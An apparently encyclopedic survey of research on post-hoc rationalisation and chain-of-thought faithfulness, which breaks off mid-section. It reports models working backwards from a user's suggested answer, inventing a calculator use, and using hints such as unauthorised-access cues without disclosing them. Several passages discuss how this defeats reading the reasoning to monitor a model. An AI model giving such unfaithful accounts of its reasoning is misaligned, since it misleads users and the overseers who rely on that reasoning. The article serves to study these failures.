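# Post-hoc rationalisation in language models: explanations generated after the answer has been settled

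## What it means for an explanation to come after the answer

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. When asked a question, it can give reasons as well as an answer. Often it writes the reasons first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Developers now train many models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out to be right. Users read the reasoning to check the answer. Safety researchers read it, or have a second model read it, to judge what the first model is doing. Both practices assume that the written reasoning had something to do with how the model reached its answer.

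Post-hoc rationalisation is an explanation fitted to an answer that is already settled, meaning that the model will give that answer whatever further reasoning it would normally write. Such an explanation can be fluent, relevant and even correct, but it did not determine the answer. "Post-hoc" refers to the order of events in the computation, so the explanation may appear before or after the answer in the text.

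### Word order and causal order

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network processes everything written so far (the instructions, the question, the model's own output) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the lengthened text. Reasoning and answer come out of the same loop. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes this as a product, which in slightly simplified form is:

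p(C, A | Q) = p(C | Q) × p(A | Q, C)

Q is the question and its instructions, C is the chain of thought, and A is the answer. The first factor is the probability of the chain of thought given the question, and the second is the probability of the answer given both the question and the chain of thought.

The answer's factor contains both Q and C, so the network can use the reasoning, but it can also ignore it and compute the answer directly from the question. Suppose the answer is yes or no, and the probability of "yes" is 0.97 after every chain of thought the model is likely to write. Then the reasoning makes no difference to the answer, however good it is. If the probability is 0.9 after some chains and 0.2 after others, the reasoning matters a great deal.

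Reasoning written before an answer can still be fitted to that answer. A language model processes the whole question before it produces the first word of reasoning, and for an easy question that may be enough computation to settle the answer. An internal state that already favours "yes" can then influence both the reasoning and the written "yes", even though the written answer cannot influence the text before it.

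### Three causal patterns

Most readers who see worked steps assume a causal chain in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer. If they are right, changing a figure halfway through the steps should change the answer too.

When a language model rationalises, it first internally computes an answer from the question, then produces reasoning to fit that answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual chains of thought, similarly defines post-hoc reasoning as steps built retroactively to rationalise a predetermined answer.

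A question can also produce the reasoning and the answer independently, which is the common-cause pattern. Both are typical of what that kind of question elicits, and when they agree, it is because they share a source. *FaithCoT-Bench* has a separate but overlapping category, the "spurious reasoning chain", whose steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the final answer. Such a chain is faulty reasoning, but it need not have been shaped to support a particular conclusion.

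Rationalisation is hard to tell from a common cause from the outside. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with three observable things: the instruction, the reasoning text and the answer. They did not observe any internal leaning towards one answer, so their "common cause" category includes both patterns. They describe the behaviour in this category as explaining instead of reasoning.

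They altered one thing at a time and held the rest fixed. First they corrupted the model's reasoning, for instance by replacing its numbers with random digits. Then they restored the reasoning and added a misleading remark to the instruction, such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong one. On school-level word problems, GPT-3.5 scored 74.2% with its own reasoning and 1.8% with the corrupted version, while the misleading remark had no real effect (74.6%). This fits a causal chain in which the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. On the addition of long numbers, the same model showed nearly the reverse pattern. Corrupted reasoning barely moved its accuracy, from 78.2% to 76.4%, but the remark cut it to 22.8%, even though the original worked sum was unchanged. More than 60% of the incorrect worked sums in that task led to a correct answer, which is hard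 to explain if the sums produced the answers.

Most cases were less clear-cut. Because the model can use all earlier text at every step, the question can influence the reasoning, and both can influence the answer directly. Bao and colleagues call this pattern "full connection", and it was the most common result, appearing in 10 of their 24 combinations of model and task. Four combinations were causal chains and five were common causes. In the remaining five, neither intervention had a significant effect, as if the answer came from the question alone. These categories make the results look tidier than they were, because they are based only on statistically significant effects. Smaller effects were often present too, and the researchers concluded that no model did pure reasoning or pure explaining on any task.

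*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) repeated this analysis of 2023 models with reasoning models added. It found the causal chain in 63% of the combinations of reasoning model and task, against 30% for ordinary models. The reasoning text had no significant effect on the answer in 47% of the cases with ordinary models and about 6% of those with reasoning models. On these mathematical and logical tasks, reasoning models made much more use of what they wrote.

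These labels support only limited conclusions. The earlier study classified GPT-4 on school word problems as a causal chain, while the later one, which used fewer kinds of intervention, classified it as a case where only the question mattered. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best performers by this measure, writes a long passage of thinking followed by a shorter worked solution. Replacing the thinking with random content lowered its accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 99.0% to 98.8%, while doing the same to the worked solution lowered it to 65.2%. The test on the thinking held the worked solution fixed, so it could not detect any influence the thinking had on the answer through the solution. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the thinking had no effect.

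*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answer a model favoured before any reasoning with the answer it gave afterwards, mostly on commonsense and analytical multiple-choice questions. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason changed their answer in only 24% of cases, about the same as ordinary models (25%). Models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning changed theirs in 65%. Yet Fu and colleagues found that the answers of QwQ-32B, one of the models in the 24% group, depended on its text in five tasks out of six. Part of this gap must come from the tasks, and part arises because one study measured whether answers changed and the other whether they depended on the text.

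### Settled early, dependent on the text, true to the causes

Calling an explanation "post-hoc" can mean at least three things: the answer was settled early, the answer does not depend on the text, or the text does not name the real causes of the answer. Researchers are not consistent about which one they mean. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for any case where the answer is fixed before the chain of thought, which it calls a pre-committed answer. This definition concerns only timing. Experiments that cut or alter the reasoning measure reliance, meaning how much the final answer changes as a result. Neither timing nor reliance establishes whether the explanation is true.

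Suppose a model is asked whether it is safe to eat cooked rice that stood on the counter overnight. It answers "no" at once, then writes a paragraph about bacterial spores that survive boiling and multiply in warm rice. The model would still answer "no" without the paragraph, so the answer does not depend on that text. Yet the paragraph may well name the real cause of the answer, if a learned association between rice and those bacteria led the network to answer "no". The explanation's timing alone is therefore not enough reason to reject it.

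Suppose the user now adds that her sister, a nurse, eats such rice all the time. The model starts close to fifty-fifty, but the remark tilts its reasoning towards how thoroughly reheating kills bacteria, and it arrives at "yes". The answer was settled during the reasoning and depends heavily on the text, since the same model would have answered "no" after a paragraph about spores. But the explanation doesn't mention the sister, and without the remark about her the answer would have been different.

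Or suppose the remark about the nurse is enough by itself to produce a "yes", and the reasoning opens by citing her as the reason. Then the answer was settled before the first word of the reasoning, and the reasoning did not change it, but the explanation is still honest, at least on this point.

Both nurse cases have counterparts in the data. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added cues to their questions, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and selected the cases where the cue changed the model's answer. They then tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of reasoning. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probability of the cued option rose during the reasoning, so the reasoning influenced the answer, although it never mentioned the cue. In QwQ-32B, on hard science questions, the probability was high from the start and stayed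 roughly flat, so the reasoning had little influence, even where it openly attributed the answer to the cue.

The same paper warns against reading too much into an answer that does not change, because a model may reasonably work through the alternatives and return to its first answer. An answer probability that stays flat is somewhat better evidence of rationalisation, but not proof, because a text can accurately describe a process without contributing to it.

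An early answer can also change later. Cox and colleagues asked small models whether statements about history contained anachronisms. Removing the reasoning seldom changed the answer, but replacing it with reasoning that contained a planted mistake changed the answer more than half the time in every model. The definition of a settled answer therefore has to include the words "in the normal course", because it covers only the reasoning that the model would itself write, not text that someone has tampered with.

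### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", while faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper is about methods for explaining classifiers and was written before chains of thought were in common use, but the distinction applies directly to them.

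An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, or faithful without being convincing. In one of their examples, a system makes a decision and passes it to a separate text generator trained to imitate human-written explanations. The output will sound right, but nothing in the design ties it to how the decision was made. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two qualities. For example, a judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and take the explanation to be the model's actual grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because an unconvincing one would at least have put the judge on guard.

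They therefore argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. A rater who could see whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations than without them doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers where content words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the system works.

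Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates a process, so it loses information, and a critic can always find some input where the two diverge. They would rather ask to what degree an explanation is faithful for a given model and a given task or kind of input. That seems right for chains of thought in particular. A paragraph of English can't list the billions of arithmetic operations behind an answer, but one can reasonably ask whether it mentions the factors that determined the answer.

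People also give plausible explanations that leave out what influenced them. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop to choose the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings and explain their choice. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position unprompted, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Many readers have taken the result to show that introspection about one's own decisions is untrustworthy. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 philosophy article, disputes that reading. It argues that position is a cause of the decision process, while the proper object of introspection is the process itself, so people can fail to report the cause without failing to observe the process. Language models also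 give reasons that omit an influence an experimenter can demonstrate, but this similarity in behaviour is not evidence that the same mechanism is at work in people and models.

### Instruments for looking inside the network

Researchers can examine a language model's computation as well as the question and the text. Activations are the lists of numbers that the network computes at each token and layer. The main running list, to which each layer adds its results, is called the residual stream. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information, such as the coming answer, from the activations. AUC is a classifier score where 0.5 means chance and 1.0 means perfect separation of two classes. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to push the model towards a particular behaviour. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of the model into another to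 see whether the output changes.

A probe that predicts the answer before the model has written any reasoning shows that the information is present at that point, but not that the model uses it. Steering and patching change the activations, so they can test for an effect on what the model writes next. However, a large enough change in any direction may disrupt the model and scramble its answers, so Cox and colleagues compared steering along the direction their probe had found with steering by the same amount in unrelated directions.

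## Explanations written with the answer already in view

Readers usually can't tell from the text of a reply whether the network reached the answer or the reasoning first. But sometimes an answer is already in the model's context before it starts explaining. This may be the model's own answer, if the user asked for it before asking for an explanation, or one proposed in the question. Researchers can then study what the model does with that answer.

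### Two calculations traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, such as "a number ending in 6". They traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to an output token. The result is a diagram of these influences for one answer to one prompt. The researchers can test the diagram by suppressing a feature, or replacing it with another, and running the model again.

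When asked for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, the model wrote 95. Two paths through the network had worked in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network combined the two results to get 95.

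The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95, but the diagram shows the two parallel paths instead. The explanation is partly right, since the last-digit path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, much as a person does for 6 plus 9. But the researchers found nothing corresponding to the carrying or the separate column of tens.

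Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but it had to develop its own method of mental addition without such a guide, and nothing in training forced its explanations to match that method. On this account, the model gives the explanation a person would typically give and isn't concealing anything. The same may happen whenever a user asks how a model reached an answer it gave without written steps.

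The researchers also confirmed that the last-digit feature has the effect the diagram implies. The same feature was active when the model completed a journal citation, where the year came from adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

In another problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't work out that cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. According to the diagram, though, the model had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps consistently ended at the new one.

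This is a worse failure than the one in the addition example, where someone who believes the explanation about carrying is wrong about the method but still has the right sum. Someone who believes the cosine calculation will think the model checked the user's work, when it only repeated the user's answer.

Anthropic's researchers say that the method used in both cases captures only a fraction of the model's computation, that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human effort. The method also doesn't show why the model drew on the user's answer. The researchers chose the cosine problem because they already suspected what they would find. The case shows that a model can work backwards from an answer, but not how often models do so.

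### Reasoning manufactured for training

Some developers ask models for backward reasoning on purpose. They have plenty of questions with checked answers but few of the written derivations they need to train models to reason. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, a model receives a question and its answer and writes reasoning to connect them. Developers then train another model on that reasoning. In the notation used earlier, an ordinary chain of thought comes from p(C | Q) and a reverse one from p(C | Q, A).

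The model that trains on this material won't have the answer in view when it gets a new question, so reasoning that relies on the answer may teach it the wrong habits. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tried to measure how much reasoning relies on a visible answer. They took 10,000 questions that users had asked chatbots on the LMArena website, got a reference answer to each from a large model, and had a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, write the reasoning. Many of the answers were whole paragraphs rather than single numbers or letters.

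The first version of the paper, from February 2026, uses three measures. One, word overlap, is based on the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the reasoning and the answer, even with gaps between them. The overlap is the length of this series divided by the length of the answer, so a 45-token series and a 100-token answer give 0.45. A model can lower this score just by paraphrasing.

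Another measure uses entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely and close to zero when one is almost certain. The researchers averaged the entropy within each step of the reasoning and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. They expected real problem-solving to begin with uncertainty and settle gradually. Reasoning tied to a known answer, they thought, would be flat overall but jerky from one step to the next, as the answer kept breaking in. The score combines the two properties:

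flatness = 1 / (1 + variance / 0.1)

jerkiness = v / (1 + v)

score = √(flatness × jerkiness)

Here v is the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes divided by their average size.

The remaining measure is how much easier the answer is to predict with the reasoning than without it, in bits per token of the answer:

(1 / |A|) × log₂ [ p(A | Q, C) / p(A | Q) ]

A score of 1 means that the reasoning doubles the probability of each answer token on average. Good reasoning should also make its answer easier to predict, so Peng and colleagues treat only a disproportionately high score as a sign that the reasoning covertly includes the answer. In practice, a score is hard to interpret without another to compare it with.

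Peng and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of telling the model to keep the answer out of its reasoning. One instruction was to "reason step by step, but do not reveal the answer until the end", and a harsher instruction added threats. They also tried their own method, which starts from an outline. When they revised the paper, they replaced the entropy measure with one that compares, token by token, the model's uncertainty with and without the answer in view. The table gives scores from both versions of the paper. Lower scores mean less dependence on the answer, but the two versions use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a version.

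| Prompt | Overlap (Feb.) | Entropy (Feb.) | Answer probability (Feb.) | Overlap (revised) | Token by token (revised) | Answer probability (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48.5 | 55.9 | 37.0 | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Conceal the answer | 45.3 | 57.4 | 43.6 | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Conceal, with threats | 42.9 | 58.4 | 44.4 | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.8 | 47.2 | 34.1 | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

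In the February figures, telling the model not to reveal the answer backfired. The reasoning shared fewer words with the answer but depended on it more by both of the less visible measures. Peng and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes. People who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it. A model told not to reveal an answer may likewise have to keep the answer active to check each token against it.

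The revision weakens the result. The new token-by-token measure still shows more dependence under concealment, but the measure based on answer probability now shows slightly less. The researchers also recalculated their old measures against a baseline without the answer in view. The answer-probability measure again fell under concealment, from 17.41 to 16.19 with the harsher instruction, while the entropy score fell slightly with the mild instruction and rose slightly with the harsh one. The conference abstract of *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* still gives the February finding. It seems safe to say that telling the model to hide the answer doesn't stop the model from using it. The stronger claim that this instruction makes the model use the answer more now rests mainly on one measure.

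The white-bear explanation is also a conjecture, since Peng and colleagues didn't examine the model's activations. The model may simply have been following instructions. It was told to withhold the answer until the end, but not to disregard it, so it would naturally write text that builds up to a known conclusion.

In their alternative, the model first writes an outline to follow. Each step has one of eight labels, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description that leaves out any result ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). The model then writes the full reasoning from the outline. It can see the answer at both stages, so the text still isn't a record of how anyone found it. But the outline reduced dependence on the answer, by every measure in both versions of the paper.

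Writing the reasoning from an outline also produced better training material. The model Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, after training on reasoning from the plain prompt. It scored 56.3 after training on reasoning written from outlines, and 59.5 when a specially trained teacher model wrote both the outlines and the reasoning. All of this training lowered its score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. That score fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after training on reasoning from the plain prompt, and to 44.2 after training on the teacher's outlined reasoning.

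Peng and colleagues point out that rationalised reasoning may not explain the whole drop in mathematics, because their training questions contained little comparable mathematics. They also compared reverse reasoning with ordinary reasoning on a smaller set of 16,000 questions. On ArenaHard, which tests open-ended requests, training on plain reverse reasoning gave a score of 44.0, only slightly below the 45.2 from reasoning that a strong model had written without seeing the answer. The outline method gave 48.2.

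### Models trained to justify a supplied answer

To check whether a test can detect post-hoc reasoning, researchers need a model that they know is doing it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, set out to build one. They trained OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 examples of each of three puzzles: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate, calculating with dates, and finding the largest connected region in a grid. Each prompt gave the correct answer and asked for "plausible reasoning" to support it. For comparison, they trained a "healthy" model on the same puzzles and the same written reasoning, but left the answer out of the prompt.

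Their main test for post-hoc reasoning is a score called Necessity. It compares p₁, the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning, with p₀, the probability of the same answer when the prompt tells the model not to reason:

Necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

The score is 0 if the reasoning makes no difference and approaches 1 if the answer becomes very unlikely without it. Liu and colleagues added two more scores for other problems. Paraphrasability measures the effect of having another model reword the reasoning, which should matter only if the reasoning contains a hidden code. Substantivity measures the effect of replacing the reasoning with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated puzzle. They didn't predict how these two scores would behave in the post-hoc model, because an explanation that the model doesn't use may or may not survive rewording.

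Necessity did identify the post-hoc model on all three puzzles. The model's score moved further from its starting value as training went on, and further than the healthy model's did. But the test was easy, because the researchers left the correct answer in the prompt when they removed the post-hoc model's reasoning. A model that can copy the answer from the prompt has little need of reasoning, whatever its training. The researchers showed that Necessity can detect this situation, but not that it can detect a model that has worked out an answer silently and then made up a justification.

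Because the formula depends on the ratio of the two log probabilities, it can give very different effects the same score. If removing the reasoning cuts the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.1, Necessity is 0.91. If the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.98, Necessity is also 0.91, although the model would still give the same answer almost every time. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning matters when the model is nearly certain of its answer.

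Liu and colleagues mention other limits. Some models have trained so heavily on one format that removing their reasoning disrupts them for reasons unrelated to its content. Nobody can independently verify that a model's reasoning is healthy, so the researchers had to assume that the original model's was. They also warn that a chain of thought may pass all three tests and still not be faithful.

The trained model may not have been purely rationalising, either. The explanations it learned from were real derivations that reached the right answer, and a model that has been given an answer can still work through the problem properly, as a student can with the solution at the back of the book. The researchers argue that the model's reasoning must be post hoc because the answer was available from the start. This shows that the reasoning wasn't needed, but not that each step was made up to fit.

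### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Developers can also design a system to produce its reasoning and decision in a fixed order. Lin, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) with driving models at the carmaker Li Auto. These models take camera images and an instruction and produce either a navigation command or a path for the car to follow. One version wrote its reasoning and then its decision. Another gave its decision first and then an explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the decision it accompanies.

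The models did better when they decided first and explained afterwards than when they reasoned first. On navigation commands, the model that explained afterwards had an F1 score (which combines the share of its commands that were right with the share of the right commands it found) of 74.50, compared with 72.14 for the model that reasoned first and 73.49 for one with no written reasoning. The gaps are small but well beyond the reported standard deviation of 0.10. A robot-arm model also did better when it acted first, succeeding in 69.2% of tasks compared with 67.1% when it reasoned first, but the version without any reasoning did worst, at 62.0%.

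The two driving models differed in their training as well as in their writing order, so this comparison alone can't show that the order made the difference. A model trained on an equal mixture of both formats gives better evidence, because the same network can write in either order. It scored 74.04 when it decided first and 71.71 when it reasoned first. Lin and colleagues also tested two general video models without further training, changing only the requested order. Answering first improved both models' scores on all three tests, by between 1 and 4 percentage points.

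When the written reasoning came first, it affected the model's output. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed, mismatched text, the navigation score fell from 72.14 to 11.84. When they kept the model's own description of the scene but scrambled its directions, the score fell to 16.80. Evidently the model followed the conclusion in the text even when the camera images contradicted it. Path planning depended on the text much less. With the mismatched reasoning, the average error rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. As with the altered reasoning in the experiments by Cox and colleagues, these results concern text that the model would not have written. They show that the text could override the images, but not that it normally determined the decision.

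Lin and colleagues also report that reasoning contributed exactly zero to the decision in the version that decided first. This follows from the design, and elsewhere in the paper they say that such cases should count as "not applicable". The more informative result is that this version outperformed the model trained without any explanations. Its explanations came too late to help with the decision at hand, so learning to explain decisions during training presumably improved the decisions themselves.

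Reasoning first doesn't always hurt performance. An earlier, weaker version of the driving model improved from 63.73 to 68.89 when it reasoned before deciding, and better-written reasoning brought the strongest version up to 73.85. But developers who care mainly about performance may still have good reason to make the model decide first, which makes every explanation post hoc. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations named what had actually determined the decisions, so a passenger who asked why the car turned left would get a fluent answer that might not be true.

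### When nobody supplies the answer

A model that can justify an answer it has been given doesn't necessarily reason that way when it answers freely. Even when given an answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from it on a calculation it couldn't do, but not on one it could. For the latter, Anthropic's researchers also tried a problem that required the square root of 0.64, again with an answer suggested by the user. The features showed the model computing the square root of 64, as it had written in its steps. When the researchers varied the suggestion, the model still computed 8 and reached the correct final answer, though with some second-guessing.

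When the researchers asked for the cosine without suggesting a result, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and they found no trace of a real calculation, although their method could have missed one. The explanation was false, apparently because the model had guessed a number and presented it as a calculated result, not because it had reasoned back from a target.

Liu and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without writing anything down. A small model, Qwen3-4B, got between 15% and 18% right without a chain of thought and more than 90% with one. Unlike a model that has been given the answer, a model working on such puzzles unaided will seldom have a correct answer to rationalise. It could still settle early on a wrong answer and defend it, but the experiment with supplied answers can't measure how often this happens.

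To test whether a model settles on answers early by itself, researchers must let it choose the answer. One way is to add a hint that the model can ignore, then check whether the hint changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions that influence.

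## Answers changed by a hint that the explanation leaves out

To find out whether a hint changes a model's answer, researchers ask the same question with and without the hint, which might be a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. They keep the cases where the model answers B only with the hint, then check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If it doesn't, the explanation omits something that affected the answer.

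In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) classify responses by comparing a model's answers with and without a hint. Suppose the model answers A without a hint. If the researchers hint at B and the model switches to B, they call the response motivated. If it stays with A, the response is resistant. If they hint at A and the model answers A, the response is aligned. Someone who sees only the hinted prompt and the response to it can't tell a motivated response from an aligned one, because in both cases the model gives the hinted answer and argues for it. The label "motivated" describes only the pattern of answers, so it doesn't establish that the model settled on B before it started reasoning.

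The comparison can also mistake a chance change for an effect of the hint. A model that gives A and B similar probabilities may answer differently from run to run, and some of those changes will match the hint. Running each prompt many times guards against this, but several of the studies below compare one run with the hint to one run without it.

The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) describes one of its experiments, in which the prompt began with solved multiple-choice questions whose answer was always (A). When given a new question, the models wrote reasoning that justified (A) without mentioning the pattern.

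In an example from Chua and colleagues, GPT-3.5 supported option A when given no hint, reasoning that oil spills usually make nutrients less available. When the prompt was biased towards B, it reasoned that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it persuasive.

The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats the 2023 experiments as evidence against the simple picture in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. On this reading, the reasoning stays roughly the same across similar prompts while the answer changes, so something else must be changing the answer. But in the oil-spill example the reasoning changed too, so the hint may have changed the answer by changing the reasoning.

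### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the design to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They tested six kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the option before, a visual pattern, metadata containing the answer, grading code that revealed the answer, and a statement that the answer came from unauthorised access. Young (2026) later reused these six kinds in *Lie to Me*. Chen and colleagues inferred that a model had used a hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted option.

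According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. For potentially harmful hints, the figures were 20% and 29%. Both models disclosed hints more often than comparable models without reasoning training. These percentages cover only answers that changed because of a hint, not all of the models' explanations.

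Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it didn't disclose the hint and 1,439 when it did. The difference could come from the questions alone, since disclosure was lower on harder questions, which probably take more reasoning. The Decoder instead takes it as a sign that models put considerable effort into misleading justifications. The longer reasoning also makes it less likely that Claude left out the hint because its explanation was too short.

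Chen and colleagues also tried further reinforcement learning, which improved disclosure at first, but it then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints but disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that the models often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead. Those invented reasons are better evidence of rationalisation than an omission is, although the researchers had trained this behaviour into the models.

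### Disclosure in newer models

Young tested 12 reasoning models with publicly released weights and collected 10,276 answers that had changed to match a hint. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as disclosing the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, disclosed the hint in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases.

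Young's disclosure rates are much higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that models have become more open about hints, because the rates also differ between the two studies for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judges applied different criteria.

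Young's own data show how much the disclosure rate depends on how disclosure is judged. He had asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. In a second procedure, he counted phrases such as "the professor said" as disclosure and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The table gives the disclosure rates under both procedures for the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text.

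| Hint | Answers changed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer expected by the grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase-based procedure counted nearly all the reasoning influenced by an expert's opinion as disclosure, but Claude Sonnet 4 found real dependence in only about half of it. For example, a model might write that the professor favours B and that it will work the problem out for itself, then answer B. That counts as disclosure if the reader wants to know that the hint was there, but not if the reader wants to know that it changed the answer.

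The models Young tested disclosed rule-breaking hints most often, whereas those in the 2025 study disclosed harmful hints less often than average. This may be partly because his version of the unauthorised-access hint included an explicit instruction to use the information. He also found no consistent relationship between the length of a model's reasoning and its disclosure rate. He was comparing different models, so this doesn't contradict the difference within Claude's own responses.

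Users who see only the final reply are much less likely to be told about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged it in 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but his prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room to explain how the model chose it.

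Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, applied a stricter measure to 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. They counted disclosure only when the reasoning included an explicit intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Their prompts contained cues to that preference rather than hints about a correct option. In one scenario, the question was how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue revealed the user's politics. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output.

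All 15 models stated this intention more often for plain summaries than for raw material, and more often for cues in the user's message than for cues from a tool. The researchers also calculated how often a model followed the preference silently, as a share of all the cued responses they analysed:

silent following = rate of following the cue × (1 − rate of disclosure when following)

A model that follows half the cues and discloses the cue in 60% of those cases scores 0.20. Every model scored higher for cues from tools, by 0.03 to 0.21. Each preference had only two sides, so some answers would have matched it by chance.

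Gema and colleagues then instructed the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and state how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed because the models silently followed cues in user messages more often, so the instruction is not a reliable fix. Neither this study nor Young's tested closed models from companies such as Anthropic and Google.

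Whether models use a hint silently also depends on how much work the hint requires. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families. They silently followed simple hints at well above the baseline rate, but stayed near the baseline when using the hint required a calculation. A likely reason is that the models need to write out the calculation, so it appears in their reasoning.

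### Reading the hint from the activations

Motivated and aligned responses can look the same in writing, so Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to use the models' activations to tell them apart. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, school science, algebra and commonsense. For each question, they hinted at every option in turn.

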